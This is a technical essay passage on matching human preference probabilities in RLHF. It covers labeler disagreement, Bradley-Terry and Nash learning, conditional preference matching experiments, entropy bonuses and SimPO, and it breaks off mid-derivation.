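Votes may split because labelers have different but stable tastes. For example, 70 out of 100 labelers might always choose coffee, while the other 30 always choose tea. Xiao and colleagues generally attribute split votes to such differences, which they trace to culture and personal experience. Matching preference probabilities suits this case if the model should offer each drink in proportion to the number of labelers who prefer it.

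Another fair rule, besides proportion, is to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) fit a separate Bradley-Terry reward for each known group of labelers and train the policy by this rule. If each group values its own drink at 1 and the other at 0, and there is no KL penalty, the resulting policy suggests coffee and tea equally often, whether tea drinkers are 30% of the population or 3%. In practice, it is hard to learn what a small group wants from few votes. In an experiment with film reviews, the majority preferred positive reviews and the minority preferred concise ones. An earlier version of the method served the minority poorly until the minority made up about 20% of the population. *SharedRep-RLHF* improves on this by using everybody's votes to learn the traits that all groups share.

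A 70/30 split can also arise when nobody cares much. Each labeler might choose coffee over tea seven times out of ten, depending on mood. Hardly anyone would then mind either suggestion, so the main difference is that matching preserves variety, while maximising reward gives every user the same suggestion.

The split may instead come from carelessness. Suppose everyone would choose coffee after reading both responses properly, but 30% of votes are mistakes. A matching policy would repeat those mistakes in 30% of its responses. Maximising reward works better here, because the majority of many voters is rarely wrong when their errors are independent.

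Labelers may also disagree because they are imagining different situations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes this kind of ambiguity from labeling mistakes, giving the example of a cautious answer, which people may want in safety-critical work and dislike in casual conversation. Suppose everyone wants coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, the drink prompt doesn't mention the time, and 70% of both labelers and users have the morning in mind. Always suggesting coffee suits 70% of requests, while matching the labelers' split by suggesting coffee 70% of the time and tea 30% suits 58%. The remedy is more context, because a model that knows the time can suit every request, and no choice of entropy weight can achieve that without it.

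### Asking the same person twice

Asking each labeler the same question twice can separate these cases. If tastes are stable, the two answers always match. If each labeler answers at random, choosing coffee 70% of the time, the answers match only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

Standard datasets rarely allow this test. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per person, a population in which everyone is indifferent cannot be distinguished from one split evenly between two opposing camps. They report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole mix of voter types. The time a labeler takes to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

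Asking a labeler the same question again can't distinguish indifference from carelessness, since both make answers inconsistent. It also doesn't reveal when labelers apply different standards. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can answer consistently, so their disagreement looks like a difference in values, even though clearer instructions might remove it.

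### How often labelers disagree

Papers in this debate cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% but differ on what they measure. Xiao and colleagues give 37% as the rate between annotators in the InstructGPT project and 23% as the rate between annotators and researchers at Anthropic. Slocum and colleagues give 37% as the rate between raters within HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses.

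The original papers support neither description. The 37% comes from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who created the Anthropic dataset and described it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of about 320 comparisons, so the 37% is disagreement between two kinds of judge. They also suspected that the sample was poor. In the InstructGPT project, the labelers who produced the training data disagreed with one another 27% of the time. A separate group of labelers disagreed 23% of the time, which is probably where the second figure comes from.

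We can learn little about individual prompts from even a correct agreement rate. If researchers and crowdworkers had the same mix of preferences, we would expect 63% agreement from a split of about 75/25 on every pair, or from unanimity on 26% of pairs and an even split on the rest. In the first case, a matching policy would give the less popular response a quarter of the time on every prompt. In the second, it would always give the preferred response where people were unanimous and would give each response half the time on the other prompts.

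Bai and colleagues report another result that either error or disagreement could explain. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained on the crowdworkers' choices. Averaging over many careless votes would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary differences in taste. In a population that splits 70/30, for example, two random people agree 58% of the time, while a reward model that always predicts the majority's choice agrees with a random person 70% of the time.

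How developers collect votes can also change the split before training starts. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers rate the strength of each preference, discarded comparisons with the weakest preferences, and weighted the rest equally. Suppose 50 of 100 people clearly prefer coffee, 10 clearly prefer tea, and the other 40 have weak preferences that divide evenly. The full vote is 70/30. Discarding the weak preferences leaves 50 to 10, or about 83/17, and a matching policy would be trained to match that split instead.

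Much of the apparent conflict between labelers disappears when they may declare a tie. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which two groups of annotators judged 209 pairs of responses. They gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the other 25.5%, one group preferred a response and the other saw no difference. If the annotators had been forced to choose, many of those ties would have become nearly random choices. The test was small, and its prompts included mathematics and general knowledge, where a verdict of "same quality" may mean that a group overlooked a mistake. Still, it suggests that weak preferences account for more split votes than firm opposition does, at least on prompts like these.

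Other datasets contain more conflict. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds diverging preferences in about 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, a collection of human comparisons. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, MultiPref's annotators score 0.27, and those of HelpSteer2, a similar collection with three to five annotators per pair, score 0.39. One person's vote is therefore weak evidence of how the next person would vote, whatever causes them to differ.

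### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for direct evidence of unstable answers in two datasets where people rate text from 0 to 100. People rate a model's responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The researchers searched for pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. Such gaps appeared in 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

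In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and response were identical each time. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues class 25 of the 44 cases as *non-attitudes*, where the rater had no real preference to report. They class another 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people assemble on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, one rater gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

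These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, and the researchers assigned the classes partly by judging whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about. The classes matter for the choice of objective. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, but they accept that if someone picks one response in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat that as a weak preference in training. It also does no harm if a matching policy varies its greeting because raters didn't care which one it used.

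Inconsistent ratings of dangerous requests are more worrying. One PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's control systems and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Across pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The inconsistencies did not cancel out either. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as more harmful than the other half, by 13 points on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this gap may come from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if carelessness makes people more lenient, collecting more votes won't correct the result, and maximising reward would make the model favour the lenient verdict more strongly. Ghafouri and colleagues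 leave open whether filtering out such raters improves the reward model.

### How much sharpening random error justifies

If errors are random, we can work out how much they distort a vote. Suppose a share p of labelers prefers coffee, but each labeler records the wrong choice with probability ε. Coffee's recorded share is then

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p),

which is always closer to 50% than p is. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) observes the same effect in trained reward models. After the researchers deliberately reversed some of the labels, the predicted probability of the winning response moved towards 50%. It got there faster on HH-RLHF than on some other datasets, which may mean that HH-RLHF already contained more errors. But HH-RLHF also has many more pairs of similar responses, and people can easily be indifferent between those.

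Solving for p gives

p = (recorded share − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

If 20% of votes are recorded wrongly, a 70/30 vote for coffee means that about 83% of people prefer it. If 30% are recorded wrongly, the same vote means that everyone does. The true split therefore depends on the error rate, which can't be determined from the votes alone.

A low entropy weight makes this correction only roughly. If ε is 20% and there is no reference term, recovering the true split requires α = 0.58 for a recorded 60/40 vote, 0.53 for 70/30 and 0.46 for 75/25, so no single weight is right for all three. The usual weights, 0.01 to 0.1, are far lower, and they make sense as a correction for random error only if nearly everyone would agree after careful thought. A developer who can estimate ε, perhaps from questions with known answers, could build it into the reward model instead. Matching would then aim for the corrected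 83/17 split when the recorded vote is 70/30.

### Pairwise votes can hide first choices

Even votes without errors leave out information that matching seems to need. Suppose users can get a long, a medium or a short answer. Half prefer long to medium and medium to short, and the other half have the opposite ranking. Each answer wins half of its votes against each of the others, so the reward model gives all three the same reward. The matching policy then gives each a third of the time, even though no user ranks medium first.

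The medium answer is nobody's first choice. If "matching preferences" means giving each response as often as people would pick it from the full set, the policy should give a long answer half the time, a short answer the other half, and never a medium one. A developer who wants to avoid giving anyone their last choice would instead have the policy always give the medium answer.

Equal rewards fit these votes perfectly, so the reward model's fit gives no sign of a problem. If all six possible rankings were equally common in another population, every pair would again split 50/50, but each answer would now be the first choice of a third of users. No method that uses only the pairwise shares can distinguish the two populations.

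Two votes from each person would be enough to tell the two populations apart. In the divided population, everyone who prefers long to medium also prefers medium to short, while only a third of such people do in the mixed one. Halpern and colleagues also describe work in which people pick the best of three responses, which under suitable conditions reveals essentially the whole distribution of preferences. Some developers already collect this kind of information and then discard it. For example, InstructGPT's labelers ranked several responses, but the reward model's loss used only the pairs.

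### Mixed populations

Xiao and colleagues' theorem assumes that one set of Bradley-Terry rewards describes the votes. This assumption can fail even if every voter follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, because averaging their choice probabilities does not generally produce another Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose half of the labelers are indifferent between coffee, tea and water. For the other half, the values of exp(r) are in the ratio 100 : 10 : 1. Coffee then beats tea in 70% of all votes, and tea beats water in 70%. Under a single Bradley-Terry model, the odds of coffee beating water would be the odds of coffee beating tea multiplied by the odds of tea beating water, so coffee would beat water in 85% of votes. The actual figure is 75%, because the indifferent half splits evenly on every pair.

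If labelers compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting rewards predict that people prefer coffee to tea 66% of the time, tea to water 66% and coffee to water 79%. The matching policy for those rewards suggests coffee, tea and water 56%, 29% and 15% of the time. If people chose directly from all three drinks, the shares would be 62%, 21% and 17%. The policy matches the reward model exactly, as the theorem guarantees, but the reward model only approximates people's preferences.

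The gap can be much wider. For example, three equal groups could each follow a Bradley-Terry model with strengths in the ratio 100 : 10 : 1 from first choice to last. One group ranks coffee first, tea second and water last. Another ranks tea, water, coffee, and the third ranks water, coffee, tea. Coffee then beats tea, tea beats water, and water beats coffee, each with 61% of the vote. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, in which the majority preferences form a loop even though each group's ranking is consistent. The best-fitting rewards are all equal, so the reward model predicts 50/50 for every pair and fails to predict any of the three majorities.

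### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which needs no reward model, can handle such cycles. Formally, it is a game between two policies, π and π′, that respond to the same prompt, and its solution is the π with the best guaranteed share of the vote:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π's response beats π′'s response).

In practice, developers approximate the solution by training a policy against versions of itself.

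A *Condorcet winner* is a response that beats every other response in a majority vote. If there is one, NLHF always outputs it. There always is one when votes follow the Bradley-Terry model without ties.

It mixes responses when there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose 60% of people prefer coffee to tea, 70% prefer tea to water, and 65% prefer water to coffee. The table shows the percentages each method would produce if labelers compared every pair equally often and there were no reference model.

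| Method | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising the fitted reward | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Matching the fitted rewards | 31 | 38 | 31 |
| Nash learning | 44 | 33 | 22 |

Tea gets the highest reward because it wins the largest share of its comparisons, but 60% of people prefer coffee to tea. The NLHF policy avoids this problem because, whichever drink an opponent suggests, exactly half of people on average prefer the policy's suggestion.

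In a three-way cycle, NLHF gives each drink a probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two. It suggests coffee most often because tea beats water by the widest margin, 40 points. This mix keeps some variety, but its percentages don't represent people in proportion to their numbers.

Suppose juice loses to each of the three drinks in the cycle by 51 to 49. NLHF never suggests juice, although nearly half of people prefer it in each comparison. Shi and colleagues describe this as a desirable property called *Smith consistency*, which means that the policy uses only responses from the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. Someone who wants minority preferences to have a share of the responses would consider this property a defect.

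NLHF has one clear advantage over matching. Halpern and colleagues note that adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change the NLHF solution, whereas a matching policy gives a response more probability for every extra copy. But a copy with even tiny differences can change the NLHF solution.

### Why a different payoff does not produce matching

If the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model and the payoff is the log odds of the vote instead of the vote share, the game reduces to maximising reward. More generally, Shi and colleagues prove that the game always selects a Condorcet winner if and only if the payoff for losing a majority vote is lower than for a tie, and the payoff for winning one is at least as high as for a tie. Almost any natural payoff meets this condition, and none that does will match Bradley-Terry votes.

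Their impossibility theorem also covers less natural payoffs. It assumes a target policy that gives every response a nonzero probability. The payoff is a constant when both players give the same response, and otherwise a smooth function of the ratio between the two responses' target probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this ratio is the odds of the vote, so a developer could estimate it from comparisons. Neither the constant nor the function may depend on the target policy or on the number of possible responses. The theorem states that no choice of constant and function makes the target policy the only solution for every possible target.

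The proof starts from the requirement that the target policy be the only solution. If some of the opponent's responses did worse than others against the target policy, the policy could change slightly without giving the opponent anything to exploit, so the target would not be the only solution. All of the opponent's responses must therefore give the same payoff. The payoffs have to work for every target, so this must remain true when a little target probability is moved from one response to another. Only one family of functions meets that condition, and its constants depend on the number of responses, which the assumptions forbid.

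The drinks example shows where the dependence comes from. Suppose a player earns 1 when both players suggest the same drink, and otherwise loses the odds against their own drink. After a 70/30 vote for coffee, a player loses 3/7 for suggesting coffee when the other suggests tea, and 7/3 for suggesting tea when the other suggests coffee. A player who suggests coffee 70% of the time earns 0 on average whatever the opponent does, while any other mixture can average less than 0, depending on the opponent. So with two drinks, the game leads players to match the vote shares.

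If water is added, so that the choice probabilities are in the ratio 7 : 3 : 2, and the payoff for identical suggestions stays at 1, the best policy suggests coffee 67% of the time instead of 58%. Raising that payoff to 2 makes the policy match the choice probabilities again. With n possible responses, the payoff must be n − 1 for them to match. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, and nobody knows how many of them should count as possible responses.

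The theorem leaves open whether a continuous payoff that isn't smooth could succeed. It doesn't apply to reward training with an entropy term. In Shi and colleagues' game, the payoff for each pair of responses is fixed in advance, whereas the entropy term, −log π(y|x), depends on how often the policy gives each response. The more often the policy suggests coffee, the smaller this term becomes for coffee, so the balance adjusts without anyone needing to know how many alternatives there are.

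## Can probabilities be matched over whole texts?

An entropy term can be used without knowing how many responses are possible, but that number still affects what a matching policy generates. When the only options are coffee and tea, matching divides all the probability between them. A language model can also generate every other string of tokens, and matching gives each one, even a meaningless one, a probability proportional to exp(r).

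### Nonsense outnumbers sense

OPT-1.3B, the smaller of the two models that Xiao and colleagues trained, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so it can generate about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token strings. Suppose 100 tokens would make sense at each position, giving 10²⁰ sensible strings. Suppose also that the reward model scores every sensible string 20 points above every nonsensical one. The 20-point difference multiplies a sensible string's weight by e²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁸. The sensible strings then have a combined weight of about 5 × 10²⁸, compared with about 10⁴⁷ for the rest, so the matching policy generates a sensible string about once in 2 × 10¹⁸ draws.

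The same conclusion follows from the objective. A policy that gives all ten-token strings equal probability has an average reward of about 0 and an entropy of 108, for a total of about 108. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over the sensible strings has a reward of 20 and an entropy of 46, for a total of 66.

For half of the output to make sense, the lead would have to be 62, and it would have to grow by 6.2 with each extra token, reaching 622 for strings of 100 tokens. No reward model could learn such large leads from votes. A lead of 62 means that labelers would choose the nonsense once in 10²⁷ comparisons, and the dataset that Xiao and colleagues used has only 112,000 training examples. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss also does little to widen a lead that is already large, since a pair with a lead of 12 adds only 0.000006 to the loss.

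None of this contradicts the matching theorem. The policy still suggests coffee 7/3 times as often as tea, but it almost never suggests either.

Xiao and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained with the plain matching objective. They measured *perplexity*, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a policy gives to the tokens it generates. A policy that always chose among n equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of n. On 12,500 test prompts, OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,343.56 after matching, compared with about 7 after training with a KL penalty. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 7.15 and 5.48.

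The Llama samples were poor, even though the result looks mild. In one, the model wrote that birds fly south because the north suits them best, then repeated the explanation word for word. Another was mostly the word "thank" repeated. The theory predicts random strings, which almost never repeat one word, so training had evidently damaged the model without bringing it near the matching policy. Perplexity is also a poor test for this damage, since a model that confidently repeats itself scores well.

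If the set of possible responses is small and known in advance, such as the options in a survey question, a developer can avoid the problem by restricting the model to those options and matching its probability for each one to that option's share of the votes.

### Nine ways to suggest tea

Even without the nonsense, matching would give an opinion more probability for every extra wording, so a minority opinion with enough wordings could overtake the majority's. Suppose the model can suggest coffee in one wording and tea in nine, and 70% of people prefer the coffee response to each tea response. Matching then gives the coffee response a weight of 7 and each tea response a weight of 3. The tea responses have a total weight of 27, so the model suggests tea 79% of the time.

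The cause is *Luce's choice axiom*, the Plackett-Luce assumption that other options never change the odds between two responses. Real choices violate it when some options are near-copies. If people saw all ten responses at once, about 70% would presumably still pick coffee, and the other 30% would split evenly among the nine wordings of tea. The odds of coffee against any one wording would then be 21 to 1, not 7 to 3.

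*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) studies near-copies at an earlier stage, when developers fit the rewards. It calls a fitting method robust if adding near-copies of existing responses does not significantly change the reward function, and shows that one method is not robust. Robust rewards are useful for a policy that maximises reward, because the number of wordings then has little effect on which opinion wins. But they guarantee the paraphrase problem for a matching policy. Tea's total weight stays the same only if the reward of each of its nine wordings falls by log 9, or about 2.2, and a robust method leaves the rewards nearly unchanged.

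A developer could subtract the 2.2 after fitting the rewards, but would first have to decide which texts express the same opinion and how many there are. This is harder for long responses because the number of possible wordings grows exponentially with length.

Length is a problem even without paraphrases. If the model may generate up to 256 tokens, 99.998% of the possible strings have exactly 256. A matching policy would therefore almost always generate the longest text allowed, unless the reward model strongly favoured shorter ones.

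### Choosing one token at a time

Both counting problems shrink if the options are next tokens instead of complete texts. *TokenRatio* applies the Bradley-Terry model to the choice of each token given the text so far, and aims to recover the best token-level policy from ordinary votes on whole responses. At each step the language model has 50,272 options instead of 10⁴⁷. If 100 of them make sense and each have a reward 20 higher than the rest, a policy that matches the token-level choice probabilities picks a nonsensical token about once in a million steps.

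This would also help with some paraphrases. If all nine suggestions of tea began with "Tea" and the model matched a 70/30 split on the first token, tea would appear 30% of the time, however many wordings followed. But the nine would count separately again if they began with different words.

However, people vote on whole responses rather than tokens. A vote for coffee over tea doesn't show what the labeler thought of each word, so estimating token-level preference probabilities requires further assumptions. A policy that matches them also generally won't match the choice probabilities for whole responses, which Xiao and colleagues' theorem is about.

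### Conditional preference matching

Xiao and colleagues keep whole responses as the options but exclude nonsensical ones. They divide all possible responses to a prompt into a regular set, where they expect the reward model to be reliable, and the rest. Ideally, the policy would match the choice probabilities within the regular set and never generate anything else. Imposing so many constraints during training is hard, so they replace the ban on other responses with a penalty. For a regular response, the objective adds −log π(y|x) to the reward, as plain matching does. For any other response, it adds −log(π(y|x)/ε), where ε is a small number.

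The entropy term has a weight of 1 in both cases, and adding log ε lowers the reward of every irregular response. The best policy therefore gives regular responses probabilities proportional to exp(r) and irregular ones probabilities proportional to ε × exp(r). Within the regular set, the ratios between these probabilities exactly match those of the choice probabilities, whatever the value of ε and however the developer chose the set. As ε approaches 0, so does the probability of an irregular response.

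To decide which responses are regular, they use the reference model. A response belongs to the set if π_ref(y|x) is at least a threshold c. They also replace the fixed ε with π_ref(y|x), which gives the objective they call *conditional preference matching*:

- for responses with π_ref(y|x) ≥ c, reward − log π(y|x);
- for all other responses, reward − log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

The second line is the usual objective with a KL penalty of weight 1. Replacing ε with π_ref solves the counting problem because the reference probabilities of all irregular responses add up to at most 1, however many there are. In the ten-token example, a fixed ε would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ to stop nonsense from dominating.

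However, the reference model still influences irregular responses. A response that is very unlikely under the reference model falls outside the set, so its probability still includes its low reference probability as a factor. Conditional matching therefore doesn't prevent the kind of preference collapse that Xiao and colleagues set out to fix, in which a popular response disappears because the reference model hardly ever gives it.

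### Why the threshold must apply to tokens

In the experiments, c was 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. If these thresholds applied to whole responses, nearly every response would be irregular. At most ten responses to a prompt can each have a probability of 0.1 or more, and a 100-token response with a perplexity of 5 has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Conditional matching would therefore give the same results as a KL penalty at all three thresholds.

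The results differ greatly between thresholds, which makes sense only if the training program compared c with the probability of each token. Let q_t be the reference model's probability for token t, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The objective then adds log q_t to the reward for every token with q_t below c and nothing for the others, so the best policy is

π(y|x) ∝ exp(r(x, y)) × (the product of q_t over the tokens with q_t < c).

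A KL penalty of weight 1 would include every q_t in the product, whereas conditional matching treats the tokens above the threshold as if the reference model were certain of them. *SparsePO* (2024) applies a related idea to direct preference optimisation. It keeps only some tokens close to the reference model, so that the rest can move further from it and responses can be more diverse.

With a threshold on tokens, the theorem guarantees matching only between responses whose below-threshold tokens have the same product of reference probabilities, the simplest case being two responses with no below-threshold tokens. Suppose the two drink suggestions differ only in the last token, and the reference model gives coffee 40% and tea 60%. With c = 0.3, both are above the threshold, and the policy reproduces the 70/30 vote exactly. If the reference model instead gives coffee 10% and tea 90%, coffee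 falls below the threshold, so its weight is 7 × 0.1 and tea's is 3 × 1. The policy then suggests coffee 19% of the time, slightly further from the vote than the 21% under a KL penalty of weight 1.

Most long responses contain some tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability. A single token with a probability of 0.01 divides a response's weight by 100, which is more than enough to reverse a 70/30 vote, so exact matching is probably rare in ordinary text.

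The formula also favours long responses. Suppose that after suggesting coffee, the reference model stops 40% of the time and otherwise adds one of two equally likely words, then faces the same choice again, up to a limit of ten added words. All three options have probabilities of at least c = 0.3, so none of them reduces a response's weight. If the rewards are equal, every response has the same weight, and there are 2ⁿ responses with n added words. The policy therefore adds nine words on average and reaches the limit half the time, while the reference model adds 1.5 words on average and reaches the limit 0.6% of the time. A KL penalty would leave the reference model's figures unchanged.

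A lower threshold strengthens the effect. The weights of all possible next tokens always sum to 1 under a KL penalty, before counting the rewards, but under conditional matching they can sum to as much as 2 when c = 0.5, 3.1 when c = 0.3 and 10 when c = 0.1. Each step where the weights sum to more than 1 increases the total weight of the longer texts that pass through it.

### What the experiments found

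Xiao and colleagues tested conditional matching on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B with a public version of Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. They used 20% of the data for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning with PPO. They stopped training the reward models early to limit overfitting.

Their main measure is the *matching divergence*. For each test prompt, they generate two responses, y₁ and y₂, and calculate how the policy divides its probability between them, π(y₁|x)/[π(y₁|x) + π(y₂|x)]. They calculate the reward model's split in the same way, take the KL divergence of the policy's split from the reward model's, and average over prompts. A value of 0 means the two splits are the same for every pair.

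The table gives the results at β = 1, the value the theory requires. The entropies must be per-token averages, because a whole response of 100 tokens or more would have an entropy far above 2.

| Model and objective | Matching divergence | Average length (tokens) | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, c = 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 10.73 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-7B, c = 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
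| Llama-2-7B, c = 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 5.08 | 0.96 |
| Llama-2-7B, KL penalty | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| OPT-1.3B, c = 0.1 | 1.10 | 256 | 20.82 | 0.60 |
| OPT-1.3B, c = 0.3 | 0.97 | 257 | 7.94 | 1.20 |
| OPT-1.3B, c = 0.5 | 0.89 | 241 | 6.78 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B, KL penalty | 1.17 | 89 | 6.64 | 1.84 |

Conditional matching had a lower matching divergence than the KL penalty in every setting. With the best threshold, the reduction ranged from 13% to 41% across both models and all three values of β. The paper's headline figures are reductions from 2.23 to 1.57 (29%) on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 (41%) on OPT-1.3B. The OPT figure comes from β = 0.1, where the reward to match is ten times the fitted reward. At β = 1, the largest reduction on OPT was 24%.

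The response lengths match the token-level formula's prediction. At c = 0.1, the average was 256 or 257 tokens in all six settings, so nearly every response must have run to the maximum length. Responses were shorter at c = 0.5 but still far longer than under the KL penalty.

Conditional matching gave lower entropy per token than the KL penalty in all 18 settings, which is surprising for an objective meant to preserve variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that it steers the model towards responses above the threshold, and the formula supports this explanation. Suppose the reference model gives one token a probability of 50% and splits the rest among hundreds of rare tokens. With c = 0.3, the common token's weight rises to 1 while the rare tokens' combined weight stays at 0.5. If nothing else distinguishes them, the common token's share rises from 50% to 67%.

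However, the objective rewards the entropy of whole responses, which the policy can increase by writing more. On Llama-2-7B at c = 0.3 and β = 1, it writes 254 tokens with an entropy of 0.79 per token, for a total of about 200, while the KL-trained policy's total is about 113. Much of the extra entropy therefore comes from longer text, which is unlikely to help a user who wanted to see a less common opinion.

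Xiao and colleagues recommend a threshold between 0.3 and 0.5 because perplexity rises sharply at 0.1. They acknowledge that using the reference model to judge whether text is natural seems somewhat arbitrary, and they expect larger models to give better results.

### What the matching divergence measures

A language model's probability for a response depends heavily on length, and this can overwhelm the votes' effect on the matching divergence. If one response has 100 tokens, another has 120, and each token has an average log probability of −1 (close to the KL-trained Llama model's average), the policy's odds in favour of the shorter response are about e²⁰, or 5 × 10⁸ to 1. The reward model, by comparison, may split the same pair 60/40. Chance differences between long texts of equal length can also produce very lopsided odds.

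Suppose the reward model's probability for the first response in a pair is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A policy that ignored the rewards would then have an average divergence of 1.00 if it put all its probability on one of the two responses, or 0.31 if it always divided its probability equally. The best scores in the experiments, 1.33 on Llama-2-7B and 0.68 on OPT-1.3B, both at β = 0.1, are well above 0.31. The real rewards may be distributed differently, especially at β = 0.1, but these policies were probably still far from matching the reward model's probabilities.

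The improvement over the KL penalty may also come partly from length. If nearly all responses reach the length limit, the two responses in a pair have the same length, and the largest source of lopsided odds disappears. The matching divergence could then fall even if the policy had learned nothing about which responses people prefer. Comparing the objectives on pairs of equal length would test this, as would counting how often each policy expresses a given opinion. Xiao and colleagues list the effect of response length on rewards and preferences as an important question for future research.

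Another weakness of the comparison at β = 1 is that the KL-trained policies had barely moved from the reference model, so the experiment largely compares conditional matching with the fine-tuned model from before reward training. The policies' reported KL divergences from the reference model were 0.01 on Llama-2-7B and 0.00 on OPT-1.3B, after rounding. Successful training could produce divergences this small. If rewards for the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight 1 has a divergence of only 0.5 for a whole response, or 0.005 per token over 100 tokens.

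### Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus

Çağatan and Akgün studied the related question of whether reinforcement learning works with an entropy bonus and no reference term. They trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. The training algorithm, RLOO, generates several summaries of a post and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. GPT-4o-mini then judged the models' summaries against reference summaries from the dataset.

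The supervised models won 30–35% of these comparisons, and well-tuned training with a KL penalty raised the 1B model's win rate to 50–55%. With an entropy bonus and the same learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the 1B model *overoptimised* at every bonus tested, meaning that it learned to score well with the reward model while its summaries got worse. Cutting the learning rate to 10⁻⁷ raised the win rate to about 50% with or without the bonus, so the slower training, rather than the entropy bonus, seems to have prevented overoptimisation.

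Results were worse with the 2.8B model. No version trained with an entropy bonus beat the supervised model, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, while training with a KL penalty worked at a rate 20 times higher. Each configuration used a single random seed, so small differences between win rates may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain failure across a range of bonuses and two learning rates.

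Entropy fell and then levelled off in the successful runs but rose in the overoptimised ones, which suggests that the bonus can reward a policy for drifting into strange text. The policy's divergence from the reference model grew almost steadily throughout training with the bonus. The 1B and 2.8B models ended up at nearly the same distance from their reference models, but only the larger one collapsed, so no single safe distance applied to both.

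Çağatan and Akgün also checked whether the training algorithm caused the overoptimisation. RLOO's updates use PPO's clipping rule, which limits how much each update can gain from changing a response's probability. Tightening the limit from 0.2 to 0.0001 did not prevent the 2.8B model from overoptimising. In a run where the KL penalty was too weak to prevent overoptimisation, the size of successive changes still stayed stable. The choice of objective therefore matters, although the algorithm may also contribute.

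They then reversed the sign of the bonus, so that training penalised entropy. With a suitable weight, the entropy penalty kept the 1B model stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and produced a win rate competitive with the KL penalty's. It gave no stable improvement on the 2.8B model, where the policy either stopped improving or overoptimised.

The entropy weights behind these results were far too small to test matching. Çağatan and Akgün divide the bonus by response length and use coefficients between 0.01 and 0.5. For a 50-token summary, the largest coefficient gives an entropy weight of α = 0.01 on the whole response, and matching would need a coefficient of 50. At α = 0.01, the best policy raises the odds of a 70/30 vote to the 100th power, which is close to pure reward maximisation. They also normalise the rewards, which changes the effective weight again. Their evaluation uses the most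 probable token at each step, so the win rates provide little information about how varied the responses are.

The experiments do show that a small entropy bonus cannot replace the reference model in keeping a policy away from text that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Raising the bonus's weight to 1 would not fix this. It would weaken the pull towards high rewards, but the policy would then mostly produce nonsense, as it did in Xiao and colleagues' first attempt, because nonsensical strings far outnumber sensible ones.

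### Why SimPO fares better

A method without a reference model can work when it learns from recorded comparisons instead of newly generated text. The best-known example is *SimPO* (Simple Preference Optimization), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its loss for a pair of responses is

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a target margin. Here β is a scaling factor, not the reference weight. The policy's own average log probability per token serves as the reward, and the margin asks for the chosen response to win by a certain amount.

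Çağatan and Akgün show that this loss, apart from the margin, which they add separately, follows from the maximum-entropy objective if the entropy weight is α = β/|y|. They cancel a term that is the same for every response when α is constant, but then let α vary with length. If α varies throughout the derivation, the only change is an extra β/|y_w| − β/|y_l| inside the brackets. This is tiny for long responses, so their result is still a close approximation.

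This puts SimPO near the "DPO counterpart" of matching that Xiao and colleagues propose as future work. Setting α = 1 and leaving out the length adjustment and the margin gives

−log σ( log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) ),

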